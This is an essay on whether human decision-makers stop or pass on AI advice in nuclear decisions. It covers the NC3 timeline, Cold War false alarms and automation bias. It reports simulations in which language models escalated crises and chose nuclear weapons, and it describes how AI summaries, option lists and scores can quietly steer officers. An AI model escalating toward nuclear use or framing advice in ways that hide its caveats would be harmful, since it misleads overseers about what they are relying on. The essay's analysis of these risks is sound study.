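# Whether human decision-makers stop or pass on the influence of AI advice in nuclear decisions

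## How AI advice can reach a nuclear decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn a nuclear-armed state of attack, support its leader's decision and carry the leader's orders to the forces. The US network includes about 250 ground, space and airborne systems, according to estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Computers in the network have processed warning data since the Cold War. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, is newer. Armed forces are adopting it for intelligence and planning, and several proposals would use it for missile warning.

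AI can affect a decision to use nuclear weapons even when a human makes it. Software might flag a satellite image, estimate the odds that a military exercise is cover for an attack, condense forty intelligence reports into one page, or rank possible responses. These outputs are advisory because the person who receives them remains formally free to reject them. Software that produces them for a human decision-maker is called an AI decision-support system. Much of the public debate concerns machines that launch weapons by themselves. The United States and China stated in 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the Congressional Research Service, in *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), found it unclear whether either country had acted on the statement. People who study AI advice disagree about what humans do with it, and their disagreement is hard to follow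 without knowing where in the decision chain the advice could enter. The main example here is the American chain because so much of it is public.

### From the sensor to the President

Infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust of a long-range missile, whose engines burn for several minutes after launch. The US Space Force operates these satellites, along with large ground radars that detect the missile later in its flight. The data go to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands American nuclear forces. The warning system follows a principle the military calls dual phenomenology, which holds that an assessment should draw on two information sources that work by different physics, such as infrared light and radar. A fault that causes a false detection by an infrared sensor will not usually cause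 one by a radar. Evidence is independent in this sense when its errors have different causes from those of the source it is meant to check.

A 1980 U.S. Senate report divided missile warning into two steps, identifying a launch and assessing whether it threatens the continent. People have long done the second step. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the routine followed at the time for foreign launches. NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference call. The director then told everyone on the call whether the launch was a threat.

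A more worrying launch led to a larger call. White House procedures from the late 1970s, held by the National Security Archive, put only a duty officer on the line for a "Threat Assessment Conference". If NORAD rated its assessment medium or high, the call immediately became a "Missile Attack Conference" and the National Security Adviser joined. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told the National Security Adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, about a lower-level call the previous night. Two missiles had gone up from a site in the Kuril Islands, which was not unusual, but the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The call ended after five minutes, once NORAD and the Pentagon knew that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

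Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who co-founded the disarmament group Global Zero, drew up a minute-by-minute schedule for a modern U.S. nuclear launch decision. The schedule, in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), assumes that Russia attacks and the President chooses to fire back before the warheads land.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the plume and send the data to the warning centres |
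| 4 | Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear missile threat to North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the President and dial in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the President on the threat, the response options and their consequences, and makes a recommendation |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; the teams confirm the attack, and computers update the predicted impact areas |
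| 10 to 17 | The President hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17 to 20 | The President names an option and proves his identity with codes; the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20 to 27 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the land-based missiles and fire them |
| 27 to 30 | The first incoming warheads detonate |

On this schedule the President has about eight minutes, and the briefing takes one of them. The Congressional Research Service's separate brief on launch authority reports a similar estimate by outside analysts of less than 10 minutes, within a flight time of around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half that from a submarine closer to the coast. These figures are unofficial reconstructions of the worst case. The President does not have to launch on warning. He can wait, since American submarines might survive an attack and bombers can leave their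 bases early. The order of events in Blair's schedule may matter as much as the timing. In the Russian scenario, the President has learned what is happening and heard his commander's recommendation by minute nine or ten, before radars detect the missiles and while the only evidence comes from infrared satellites.

The President also needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. According to Blair, the chairman or his deputy and ten other senior people would join the call if they got on the line in time, which they sometimes fail to do in exercises and real events. Blair says they listen passively unless the President asks for their views.

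In both accounts, the President receives a summary that contains an assessment of the attack, a set of options, estimates of the consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia, in Blair's scenario) and a recommendation. Neither account describes him looking at sensor data. A military aide travels with him, carrying prepared war plans in a case called the "football", and he can ask STRATCOM for something different only if there is time.

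Some nuclear decisions would allow more time. A war in Europe might escalate over days, or a President might consider using nuclear weapons first. A STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute has analysed defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities may be imminent. This notice might come minutes, days or longer ahead, probably from intelligence sources. The intelligence behind these slower decisions also affects fast ones. The Congressional Research Service reports an argument that prompt-launch options are safe enough because a President and his advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack in the present security environment. That argument depends on their existing view of the adversary, much of which comes from intelligence analysis.

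### Formal isolation

Formal isolation is a safeguard in which no AI component has a technical connection to the functions that authorise or release a nuclear weapon. It complements a human-in-the-loop rule, which requires a person to take or approve the decision before the system acts. If isolation holds, neither a software fault nor an intruder in an AI system can send a launch order through that system, and any error in the system's output must pass through at least one person before it can do harm.

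Software could still influence the decision without such a connection, at many points in the chain above. A program in an intelligence office might sort incoming reports, and its ranking would determine what a duty analyst reads in the first two minutes and what waits. Another might draft response options, and a President with eight minutes is unlikely to ask for the ones it left out. A third might attach a probability to a track on a screen. An event assessed with "no" confidence is treated as a routine launch, while "medium" confidence leads to a call to the President, so a modest change in the estimated likelihood of an attack can change who is on the call and what they discuss. These examples are inferences from the procedure, not recorded events, but none requires an unusual failure.

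Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made the fullest version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He noted that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that far more ordinary sensors, networks and weapons platforms feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. The line between nuclear and ordinary systems is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states. An analyst might use a language model (such as the one behind ChatGPT) for a report with no nuclear purpose, and the report might then shape a broader assessment that feeds nuclear planning, without any label on the part the model wrote. Shanahan's main worry is that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. Isolating the launch functions cannot help with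 this. Even if all of NC3 were isolated, information would still have to come in from outside, since warning of an attack starts there.

### Where AI is in use, planned or proposed

Whether AI is already part of NC3 depends partly on how AI is defined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), a technical primer, describes automation and AI as integral to nuclear operations for decades and predicts that the use of machine learning will grow. Shanahan, writing in the same month, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he called indirect integration all but certain. The two accounts are compatible if the AI used for decades was mostly conventional automation and Shanahan was referring to machine learning.

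In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI is one Pentagon concern among many and "is clearly taking a back seat" for now. Some work continues, for instance on using AI to protect NC3 against cyberattack. The Pentagon is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. This is reassuring about launch systems but less so about advice, because advice would reach a nuclear decision through intelligence analysis and planning.

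**Sensor processing.** American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Agahi did not report that the software had been deployed. If it were used for missile warning, it would be part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which the Congressional Research Service defines as including the warning satellites and radars. Agahi also discussed proposals to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known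 missiles and to detect faulty sensors from odd patterns in their readings. Both would help people reject false alarms.

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for more ambitious software that would fuse video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Military Times, 2026). The software should show results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It would produce "confidence-scored alerts" for use by analysts or in fully automated workflows. Military Times did not report any link to nuclear command, and the solicitation may lead to nothing that touches it. But some missile-warning radars also serve missile defence, so the two are not clearly separate.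 The confidence scores are a concern because, in the chain above, a person's rating of confidence can bring in the President. Fusion could also make errors harder to catch, because operators can check one source against another only if they can see where the two disagree. A single score for satellite and radar data hides any disagreement unless the designers keep the separate readings on the screen.

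AI is already used in intelligence analysis, but the relevance to nuclear decisions is indirect. Scharre and Depp described this use as a Pentagon priority, and Shanahan noted in 2025 that US federal agencies were piloting generative AI tools. He judged language models too brittle and opaque to trust with intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. The models have improved a great deal since he wrote, which may weaken that objection. The improvement doesn't address his point about unlabelled use, and more people will probably use the tools as they get better.

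**Planning.** Officers have said the most on the record about AI in planning. Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM until 2025, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025) reports that his successor, Richard Correll, has continued the push. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that in August 2026 Correll said the first nation to harness AI responsibly in sensing, analysis, planning, logistics, and command and control would gain a possibly existential advantage. He also wanted AI to preserve human judgment. The most concrete remarks come from a joint interview that Correll and Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command, gave to DefenseScoop. The interview survives in a Spanish version, Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos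 de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes*, so the exact wording may differ from the original. Both commanders said their staffs increasingly use AI to speed up planning for routing and asset management, and Reed said it lets his command offer Correll options sooner. These options are for moving aircraft and supplies, not for strikes, but they reach the officer who would brief the President on strike options.

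None of these officers described an AI system that writes or presents the President's warning briefing. Agahi suggested that AI could improve how officials process, verify and present information to decision-makers, but this is a proposal. Cotton's phrase about accelerating decisions may or may not cover briefing.

Claims that go further tend to rest on inference. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 article, drew on contracting records, government documents and commanders' remarks to conclude that the AI used in the Iran campaign is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. Its chief example is Rhombus, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decision-making. The contract is good evidence that the Air Force bought a forecasting tool, but it is a guess that the tool's forecasts reach STRATCOM's warning teams. The magazine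 also reported that about 25,000 of some 32,000 predictions the company's software made in 2023, or 78 percent, were accurate, but nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from that without knowing what the predictions were about. Rhombus claims that its analysis once calmed a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

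Officers can speak only in general terms about secret systems, so their silence about AI in the briefing is weak evidence that AI is absent, and no evidence that it is present.

### Too much trust and too little

If machine advice reaches the people in this chain, they can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. A driver shows it when she believes the arrival time on her navigation app although she can see that traffic ahead is at a standstill. Shanahan adds that the bias is strongest under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, conditions that fit a nuclear warning well. Shanahan's claim is about causes, though, and needs its own evidence.

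Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a driver passes a "road closed" sign because the navigation app shows the street as open. An omission error is failing to notice or act because the system raised no alert, as when someone sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. In a warning centre, a team would make a commission error if it reported high confidence because software had scored a phantom track as a missile. A filter that removes false tracks could lead to an omission error if it removed a real one, because the operators would not see it.

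Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, which means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. For example, a commuter might delete a navigation app after one bad route and go back to a road that is slower on most days. Aversion is not always the safer fault in a nuclear setting, though it can look like healthy scepticism. A watch officer who has stopped trusting a filter might ignore it when it correctly marks a track as false.

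All of these terms depend on somebody knowing how accurate the advice is. That is easy to find out for a navigation app but not for nuclear attack warning, because no state has ever had a real nuclear missile attack to test its system against. States have to use test launches and exercises instead, so people will disagree about how much trust is too much.

The firebreak view holds that a person who can weigh machine advice against other evidence, the political situation and the consequences of being wrong will reliably stop the machine's errors before they lead to nuclear action. Its supporters point to past false alarms that ended without a launch. On this view, safety depends on having such a person, with the authority to refuse, between every AI system and the weapons.

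On the laundering view, people in the chain tend to adopt the machine's framing, and each person who approves it passes it on as their own assessment. The President may then hear what sounds like several independent human judgments when the substance of all of them came from one program.

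## The case that human judgment stops wrong machine advice

People who hold the firebreak view accept that one wrong estimate can reach everybody on a warning call, but they expect somebody on the call to doubt it. A watch officer has knowledge that the software lacks, such as the state of relations with the adversary that week and what a sensible attack would look like. She can wait a few minutes to see whether the evidence grows, and she can phone a radar site to check whether it shows the same thing. She is also afraid of starting a nuclear war, and she will have to answer for what she reports.

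Context and a second source can give an officer reasons to think an alarm is false, and waiting allows time for those reasons to emerge. Fear and accountability affect how much evidence she wants before she passes the alarm on. Accountability can also make her more likely to pass on a false alarm, since an officer who expects punishment for missing a real attack has a motive to report everything and leave the judgment to her superiors. A person can therefore stop wrong advice only if it conflicts with something she knows or can find out, she notices the conflict in time, and she is free to act on it.

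### Four false alarms

Most of the evidence for this view comes from the Cold War. According to the usual interpretation, for example in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, warning systems falsely indicated attacks several times, and mistaken retaliation could have followed if a human had not detected the error.

The earliest well-known case dates from 5 October 1960, when a new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland sent NORAD a warning of a Soviet missile attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent. The radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, writes that the radar station explained the echo before NORAD had told the President. His account appears in "Salvific User Error" (2026), an article in the journal Survival that the Russian-language outlet RTVI summarised with long extracts. A better-known version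 credits Roy Slemon, a Canadian air marshal at NORAD. He asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was, learned that he was in New York for the United Nations, and thought an attack that day unlikely.

Both versions could be true, but they support different lessons. Slemon used political context that radar could not supply, whereas the Thule crew found a technical error. It is unclear from the accounts how long the doubt lasted. The 99.9 percent figure is also somewhat suspect, because the radar had only just come into service and nobody had a real attack to test it against.

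On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet attack. Officers opened a conference call and checked the data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no launches. They took about six minutes to judge the attack false. By then fighters had taken off, as had the President's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. The attack was a simulation that had got into the live warning computers. Many retellings describe a training tape that someone loaded by mistake, while official accounts refer to test data and are less clear about how it reached the live computers.

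On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, many more. Duty officers called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed something else. Bomber crews started their engines before the officers on a conference call agreed that nothing was coming. A similar alarm followed three days later, and engineers blamed a failed chip in the communications equipment. To test its lines, the network constantly sent messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip had been turning some of the zeros into twos. The officers had reason to doubt the warning because the sensors showed no attack and the screens did not match.

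It is harder to say how far up the chain a false alarm got. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that William Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that a couple of hundred Soviet missiles were in flight, then called back to say there were about 2,200. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling the President. About a minute before he planned to make that call, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The hour fits the June 1980 false alarm better than the November 1979 one, to which writers often attach the story, because the November alarm came in the middle of the morning. If Gates's account is right, people stopped the error, but only after several of them had passed it on.

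The most famous case is that of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty on 26 September 1983 when a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Procedure required him to report an attack. Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Petrov was sceptical because the United States seemed unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and because he knew the system was new and relatively untested. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. According to Orlando, the reported missiles were 20 minutes from Soviet territory. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that 23 minutes passed before he realised that nothing had happened.

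Accounts of what Petrov did in that time differ. Orlando says he did nothing, while Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Petrov also said he reported a malfunction, but he told the BBC that he was never sure the alarm was false. This makes the episode weaker support for the firebreak view, because he made the report while still in doubt and happened to be right. He also thought that his colleagues, who were career soldiers trained to follow orders, would have reported an attack. Messmer says he was reprimanded for not following protocol, while Petrov said it was for gaps in his log.

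Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported the warning as real. Orlando thinks his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, given how tense relations were. Horowitz writes more cautiously that war "could have easily resulted". Soviet ground radars would have shown nothing when the warheads should have come into view, so the answer depends on whether Soviet leaders would have waited for the radar results before launching.

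The American officers of 1979 and 1980 stopped the alarms by following a procedure that required them to check, while Petrov stopped his by departing from procedure. Both are examples of human judgment, but a state can train people to run a check, and it can hardly plan on an officer doing what Petrov did.

### Recent defenders and their qualifications

Orlando's title refers to this kind of departure, in which a human "error" by the rulebook's standards saves lives. He builds on the deterrence theorists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, for whom deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation. People provide all three, and Orlando argues that their doubt, fear and caution, which look like defects next to a fast machine, help keep deterrence stable.

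Orlando acknowledges the opposing argument that leaders may have too little time to decide. Missiles fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan would arrive sooner than the roughly 30 minutes they would take from Russia to the United States, and hypersonic weapons might cut the time for a decision to three minutes. Some experts therefore want an AI version of the "Dead Hand", a system that would make retaliation certain even if the attack had destroyed part of the command network. Orlando replies that AI handles unfamiliar situations badly and cannot explain its own reasoning. His examples are the CAPTCHA tests on websites and ChatGPT-4, and newer models have improved on both. He also quotes research in which most of the language models tested escalated simulated conflicts, even from neutral starting points, and in rare cases chose nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start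 a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that a more recent King's College London study found models turning to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises.

These simulations are a good reason to keep a model from making the decision. They are much weaker evidence about advice, because no human in them received a model's recommendation and could reject it. Orlando thinks AI can be useful for data analysis and intelligence as long as it does not decide on launches, but his conclusion does not address wrong advice, which would reach decision-makers through data analysis and intelligence.

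His last argument is that because no ban on AI launch decisions can be guaranteed, a potential attacker will always have to suspect that retaliation might be automatic and free of human hesitation, and this suspicion will itself deter. He compares it to the "madman theory", on which a leader gains by seeming irrational. This complicates the rest of his article. If the absence of human hesitation deters an attacker, then hesitation weakens deterrence, and he needs to show that the benefit of stopping false alarms outweighs that loss. He may well be right that it does, but the history of false alarms is not enough to show it.

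Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, defends a narrower claim, that AI need not make nuclear war more likely. He argues that militaries test their systems because they want them to work, and that leaders dislike arrangements that limit their choices, so they have reason to keep control and to train early-warning operators against automation bias. Software that recognised a launch sooner could also give a leader more time to think. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a podcast interview about the article, he added that critics should compare AI with whatever did the job before, since people who watch for missiles have also trained on simulated data.

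But he sees too little evidence so far for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. He also offers a model of how trust changes as a technology ages. Early on, people overrate the technology, and automation bias is most likely. After some disappointments, they underrate it even as it improves, which he calls a trust gap. With experience, their trust comes to match its real performance. He thinks the early period is the most dangerous for nuclear stability, and he worries that a "future Petrov" might defer to the machine instead of thinking independently. On this model, whether human judgment stops bad advice depends on when a state adopts the technology as well as on who the operator is.

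Retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan argues that machines cannot replicate the causal reasoning, common sense, emotional awareness and moral judgment that people bring to war, and that the decision to launch must stay human, although he also calls humans forever fallible. But he doubts that human judgment protects against bad advice, because leaders in a crisis might have to act before anyone could ask what part AI had played in the intelligence behind a recommendation. He went further in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (September 2026), saying that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions. He therefore defends human judgment as a firebreak on launch authority but comes close to rejecting that view for advice.

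Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also sees uses for AI in planning and maintenance and wants to preserve human judgment in critical decisions. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, is more hopeful. He expects leaders to refuse to hand over launch authority and thinks AI support might let a president decide more carefully. None of these writers shows that a person would catch a wrong but plausible estimate, and they would have to rely on the historical record to do so.

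### Only the alarms that ended well

The record of false alarms is biased. If a false alarm had led to an all-out nuclear war, hardly anyone would be left to write its history, so the alarms we can study are the ones that people stopped. We would see no failures in the record whether people stop 99 percent of serious false alarms or only 70 percent.

Four cases would be weak evidence even without this bias. If people had a 70 percent chance of stopping each serious false alarm, they would still stop four in a row about one time in four. A longer record comes from the 1980 Senate report, which counted 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats in the eighteen months to June 1980. None of them led to a launch. Most were presumably easy to dismiss. But even if all 147 had been hard and survivorship were no problem, that many successes would only rule out a failure rate much above 2 percent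 (at 95 percent confidence). At roughly a hundred conferences a year, a 2 percent failure rate would mean two failures a year. So the record is compatible with both a very safe system and a dangerous one.

Horowitz connects this to an old dispute about whether the world avoided accidental nuclear war through luck or through skill and planning. He says that adding AI is inherently risky if it was mostly luck, but that the risk looks more manageable if planning and training prevented such a war.

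Defenders of human judgment can reasonably reply that survivorship bias distorts its success rate more than it does our knowledge of why it succeeded. We know roughly why Petrov doubted his screen and what the officers of 1979 checked, so we can ask whether decision-makers would have those reasons again.

### Whether the same reasons would be available with a mature AI system

Petrov knew his system was new, and the Thule radar was new as well. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 could get independent evidence from sensors whose readings had not passed through the faulty equipment. Most of the errors were also crude. Five missiles made no sense as a first strike, and numbers that changed from one screen to the next could not all be right.

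A mature AI warning system could remove each of these advantages. If it had run for ten years without a serious mistake, an officer would have no reason to treat it as unproven. If it fused satellite and radar data into one score, she might have no separate reading to check. Its errors would probably look more plausible too, because its developers would have trained it on simulated attacks and corrected the mistakes they found absurd. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* similarly objects that newer systems are faster, more confident and more opaque than Petrov's console. The Future of Life Institute, introducing a podcast with Horowitz and Scharre, asked whether the next officer in Petrov's position would be more likely to trust a "smart" machine.

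An officer would probably be right to trust a more accurate warning system more, and this is the hardest problem for the view that human judgment acts as a firebreak against wrong machine advice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that the system never misses one but raises one serious false alarm every ten years. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is about 1 percent, so an officer who waits is almost certainly making the correct choice. If engineers improve the system until it raises a false alarm only once in a thousand years, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 50 percent. An officer who gave the improved system the benefit of the doubt would not be showing automation bias, since her trust would match its accuracy, but she would be less likely to stop a false alarm.

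The defenders' best answer uses the same numbers. The yearly risk is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the share that people fail to stop. If people stopped 99 percent of the old system's false alarms and only half of the new one's, the risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, so the better machine would still be an improvement. If they had been stopping 99.9 percent of the old ones, the risk would rise fivefold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how reliable people were before, which is hard to estimate because of survivorship bias. Horowitz is right to ask who did the job before, but for nuclear warning nobody can answer with much precision.

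He also replies that a small trust gap might be a useful hedge, because officers who slightly underrate a good system keep the habit of checking it. But the gap is hard to maintain. He says in the interview that people find it harder to challenge an algorithm's judgment when it is right nine times out of ten than when it is right half the time. His model also relies on experience to match trust to performance, and operators get less of that experience as a system improves because they see fewer of its mistakes. Exercises with planted errors could supply some of it.

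A system's long good record might also be a poor guide to how it would perform in a nuclear crisis. Messmer points out that little data from nuclear crises exists, so a system trained on other crises could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. Operators would then be relying on confidence in the system that they had gained in peacetime.

Defenders of human judgment can still argue that an officer can use context to question a warning, however good the software is. The officer can ask why an adversary would attack today, and with so few missiles. A sensible person at any console would have asked Petrov's question, although a better console might have led him to think he was missing something. A state whose forces can survive an attack can also wait. Horowitz expects such states to take fewer dangerous risks with AI, and he worries more about countries like North Korea, which may doubt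 that they could retaliate after being hit. An officer there might have the same doubts as Petrov but much less time to act on them.

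## The case that people pass machine advice on and lend it authority

An officer can doubt a warning only if something she knows conflicts with it. People who hold the laundering view think that machine advice often removes this conflict, because it has already shaped what she knows by the time she decides. She may be as careful as Petrov and as frightened of starting a war, and still report what the software led her to believe.

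The case consists of two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is about transmission, which is how much the machine's advice changes the probability of a human decision. Suppose that officers who looked at an ambiguous track without help would report medium confidence in an attack 5 times in 100, but would do so 30 times in 100 if software had marked the track as a probable missile. Transmission would be 25 percentage points. The second is about legitimation, the extra authority that advice gains with later readers because a human has endorsed it. A general who would dismiss a score on a screen might take notice when he hears that NORAD has medium confidence in an attack, even if the officer who reported it got her confidence from the score.

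An officer could pass the score on and say that she had not checked it, which would not give it much authority. She could also reach the same conclusion from the radar data alone, and her agreement would then give the score authority it deserved. The worry is that she will only repeat the score and the general will mistake her report for a second opinion. Passing advice on is not wrong in itself, because good advice should change decisions. Software that correctly marked false tracks would be useless if officers ignored it.

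### How advice changes a decision without deference

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number one has seen and adjust too little from it. A screen might put the chance that a track is a missile at 70 percent. An officer who thinks this is far too high for a quiet day might cut it to 30 percent and report medium confidence. Without the number, she might have started from how rarely anybody launches a nuclear attack, settled on 2 percent and reported no threat. She would believe she had overruled the machine because she cut its estimate by 40 points, even though seeing that estimate had raised her own from 2 percent to 30.

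*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop about bias in nuclear crises held by the European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future European leaders. One participant thought that a low predicted probability of conflict could tempt leaders into riskier moves. Others feared that decision-makers would treat such estimates as objective truth, especially when the estimates matched their intuition.

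A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a program condenses forty overnight reports into one page. It includes the three about missile units leaving their bases but omits the one that mentions an exercise announced last month. A careful analyst who checks the page against those three reports will find nothing wrong. To find the omission, she would have to read all forty, which is the work the program was meant to save. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper about AI in the regulation of civilian nuclear plants, Stein (2026) describes a related effect called hypothesis narrowing, in which people may search less widely for other explanations once an automated system has framed the likely problem. The timing of information can also steer a discussion. Several groups at the workshop imagined AI alerts as "temporal anchors" that would reset the discussion, whatever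 the alerts contained.

Software that drafts responses to an attack limits the decision by leaving options off its list. A planning tool might produce three strike plans, from small to large. Waiting for the ground radars is not a strike plan, so the tool does not list it. The commander recommends the smallest plan, the President agrees, and both feel they have shown restraint. They chose freely among the three plans, but the list left out the most important choice, which was whether to strike or wait. Participants in the European workshop thought that fear of catastrophe already crowds out moderate and time-buying options in a crisis. A list without those options would make this worse.

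Software can influence an analyst even when it gives her no advice. If software that monitors an adversary's missile bases raises no alert, for example, she may spend her shift on another region. Stein observes that people treat such silence as informative even when it may only reflect the limits of detection or gaps in the training data. Silence does carry some information, but it is hard to know how much. If the software catches nine in ten launch preparations and rarely raises a false alert, its silence should cut her estimate of the risk to about a tenth. If it catches only half, her estimate should fall by half. For a type of missile that is new to the software, nobody knows the detection rate. Silence can also make a false alarm more convincing. An officer whose software normally detects faulty sensors may take a warning more seriously because no fault message came with it.

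The last mechanism works over years. An officer who has phoned a radar site a thousand times to check the software, and found it right every time, will probably start to skip the call. Each skipped call is a sensible use of her time. Stein calls this "learned carelessness" and warns that an aid with 95 percent accuracy may do its worst damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Colleagues may not make up for the missed checks. In one experiment Stein cites, teams did no better than individuals at responding to irregularities the automation had failed to flag, and in a real office each reviewer may assume somebody else has looked.

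The November 1979 alarm shows the danger of skipping the call to check a warning. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system assigned to combine all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulation for a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies the same sensor readings as a real attack. The officers on duty discovered the error by checking the satellites and radars directly. Software with its own direct connection to the sensors might have discovered it too, so the episode is better evidence for keeping a separate route to the data than for human insight. After ten quiet years, a watch team is more likely to neglect that route than any other part of its work.

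In all five cases the officer could truthfully tell an inquiry that she had used her own judgment. Asking her beforehand what she would do would not help much either. Stein describes cockpit studies in which pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert did so in the simulator.

### What approval adds

Because the officer is sincere, her approval persuades other people, but it also changes the form of the advice. Software might give a track a score of 70 percent, along with a warning that the model was trained on few objects of this kind. The officer reports this as "medium confidence", because people on the conference call use only terms like that. The commander bases a recommendation on her assessment and gives it to the President. The warning about unfamiliar objects is lost at the first step, and by the last one nobody mentions software.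 Nobody has hidden anything, since each person has reported a judgment in the usual way to someone who needs it short.

Participants in the European workshop said that a weak interpretation can gain authority when the right person voices it. One group considered a case in which others might act on a doubtful inference from ambiguous data simply because the speaker projected confidence. Participants also said that a provisional consensus, once formed, was socially hard to reopen. These observations are about people in general, so applying them to machine advice is an inference. If an officer repeats a program's estimate in a firm voice, her standing should add weight to it, as it would to any other opinion. Philosophers dispute whether her approval also makes the judgment hers.

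The workshop gives more support to the reverse, in which the machine lends authority to the person. When an AI output matched what a group already believed, the group treated it more as affirmation than as new evidence. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. A leader who wants to act can therefore use software to make a preference look neutral. *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) explains how the preference might have got into the software, using the example of a résumé filter that Amazon abandoned because it had learned to favour men, who had written most of the successful résumés in its training data. Early-warning software might likewise learn from its trainers to give too much weight to an adversary's routine activity. Analysts would then get their own suspicions back as a calculation, and by approving it they would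 lend it their authority.

### Argument, analogy and one workshop

Supporters of this view often start from the phrase "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* quotes an account in which the phrase has historically meant a person who verifies and analyses what the nuclear command system reports, deals with technical problems and makes the launch decision. Software could take over most of the verifying and analysing while the person kept the decision, and the requirement for a human in the loop would still seem to be met. Lin imagines an extreme case in which every step is automatic, from the satellites to a confident recommendation for the national leader. The leader is technically in the loop but has only the information that the automatic chain supplies.

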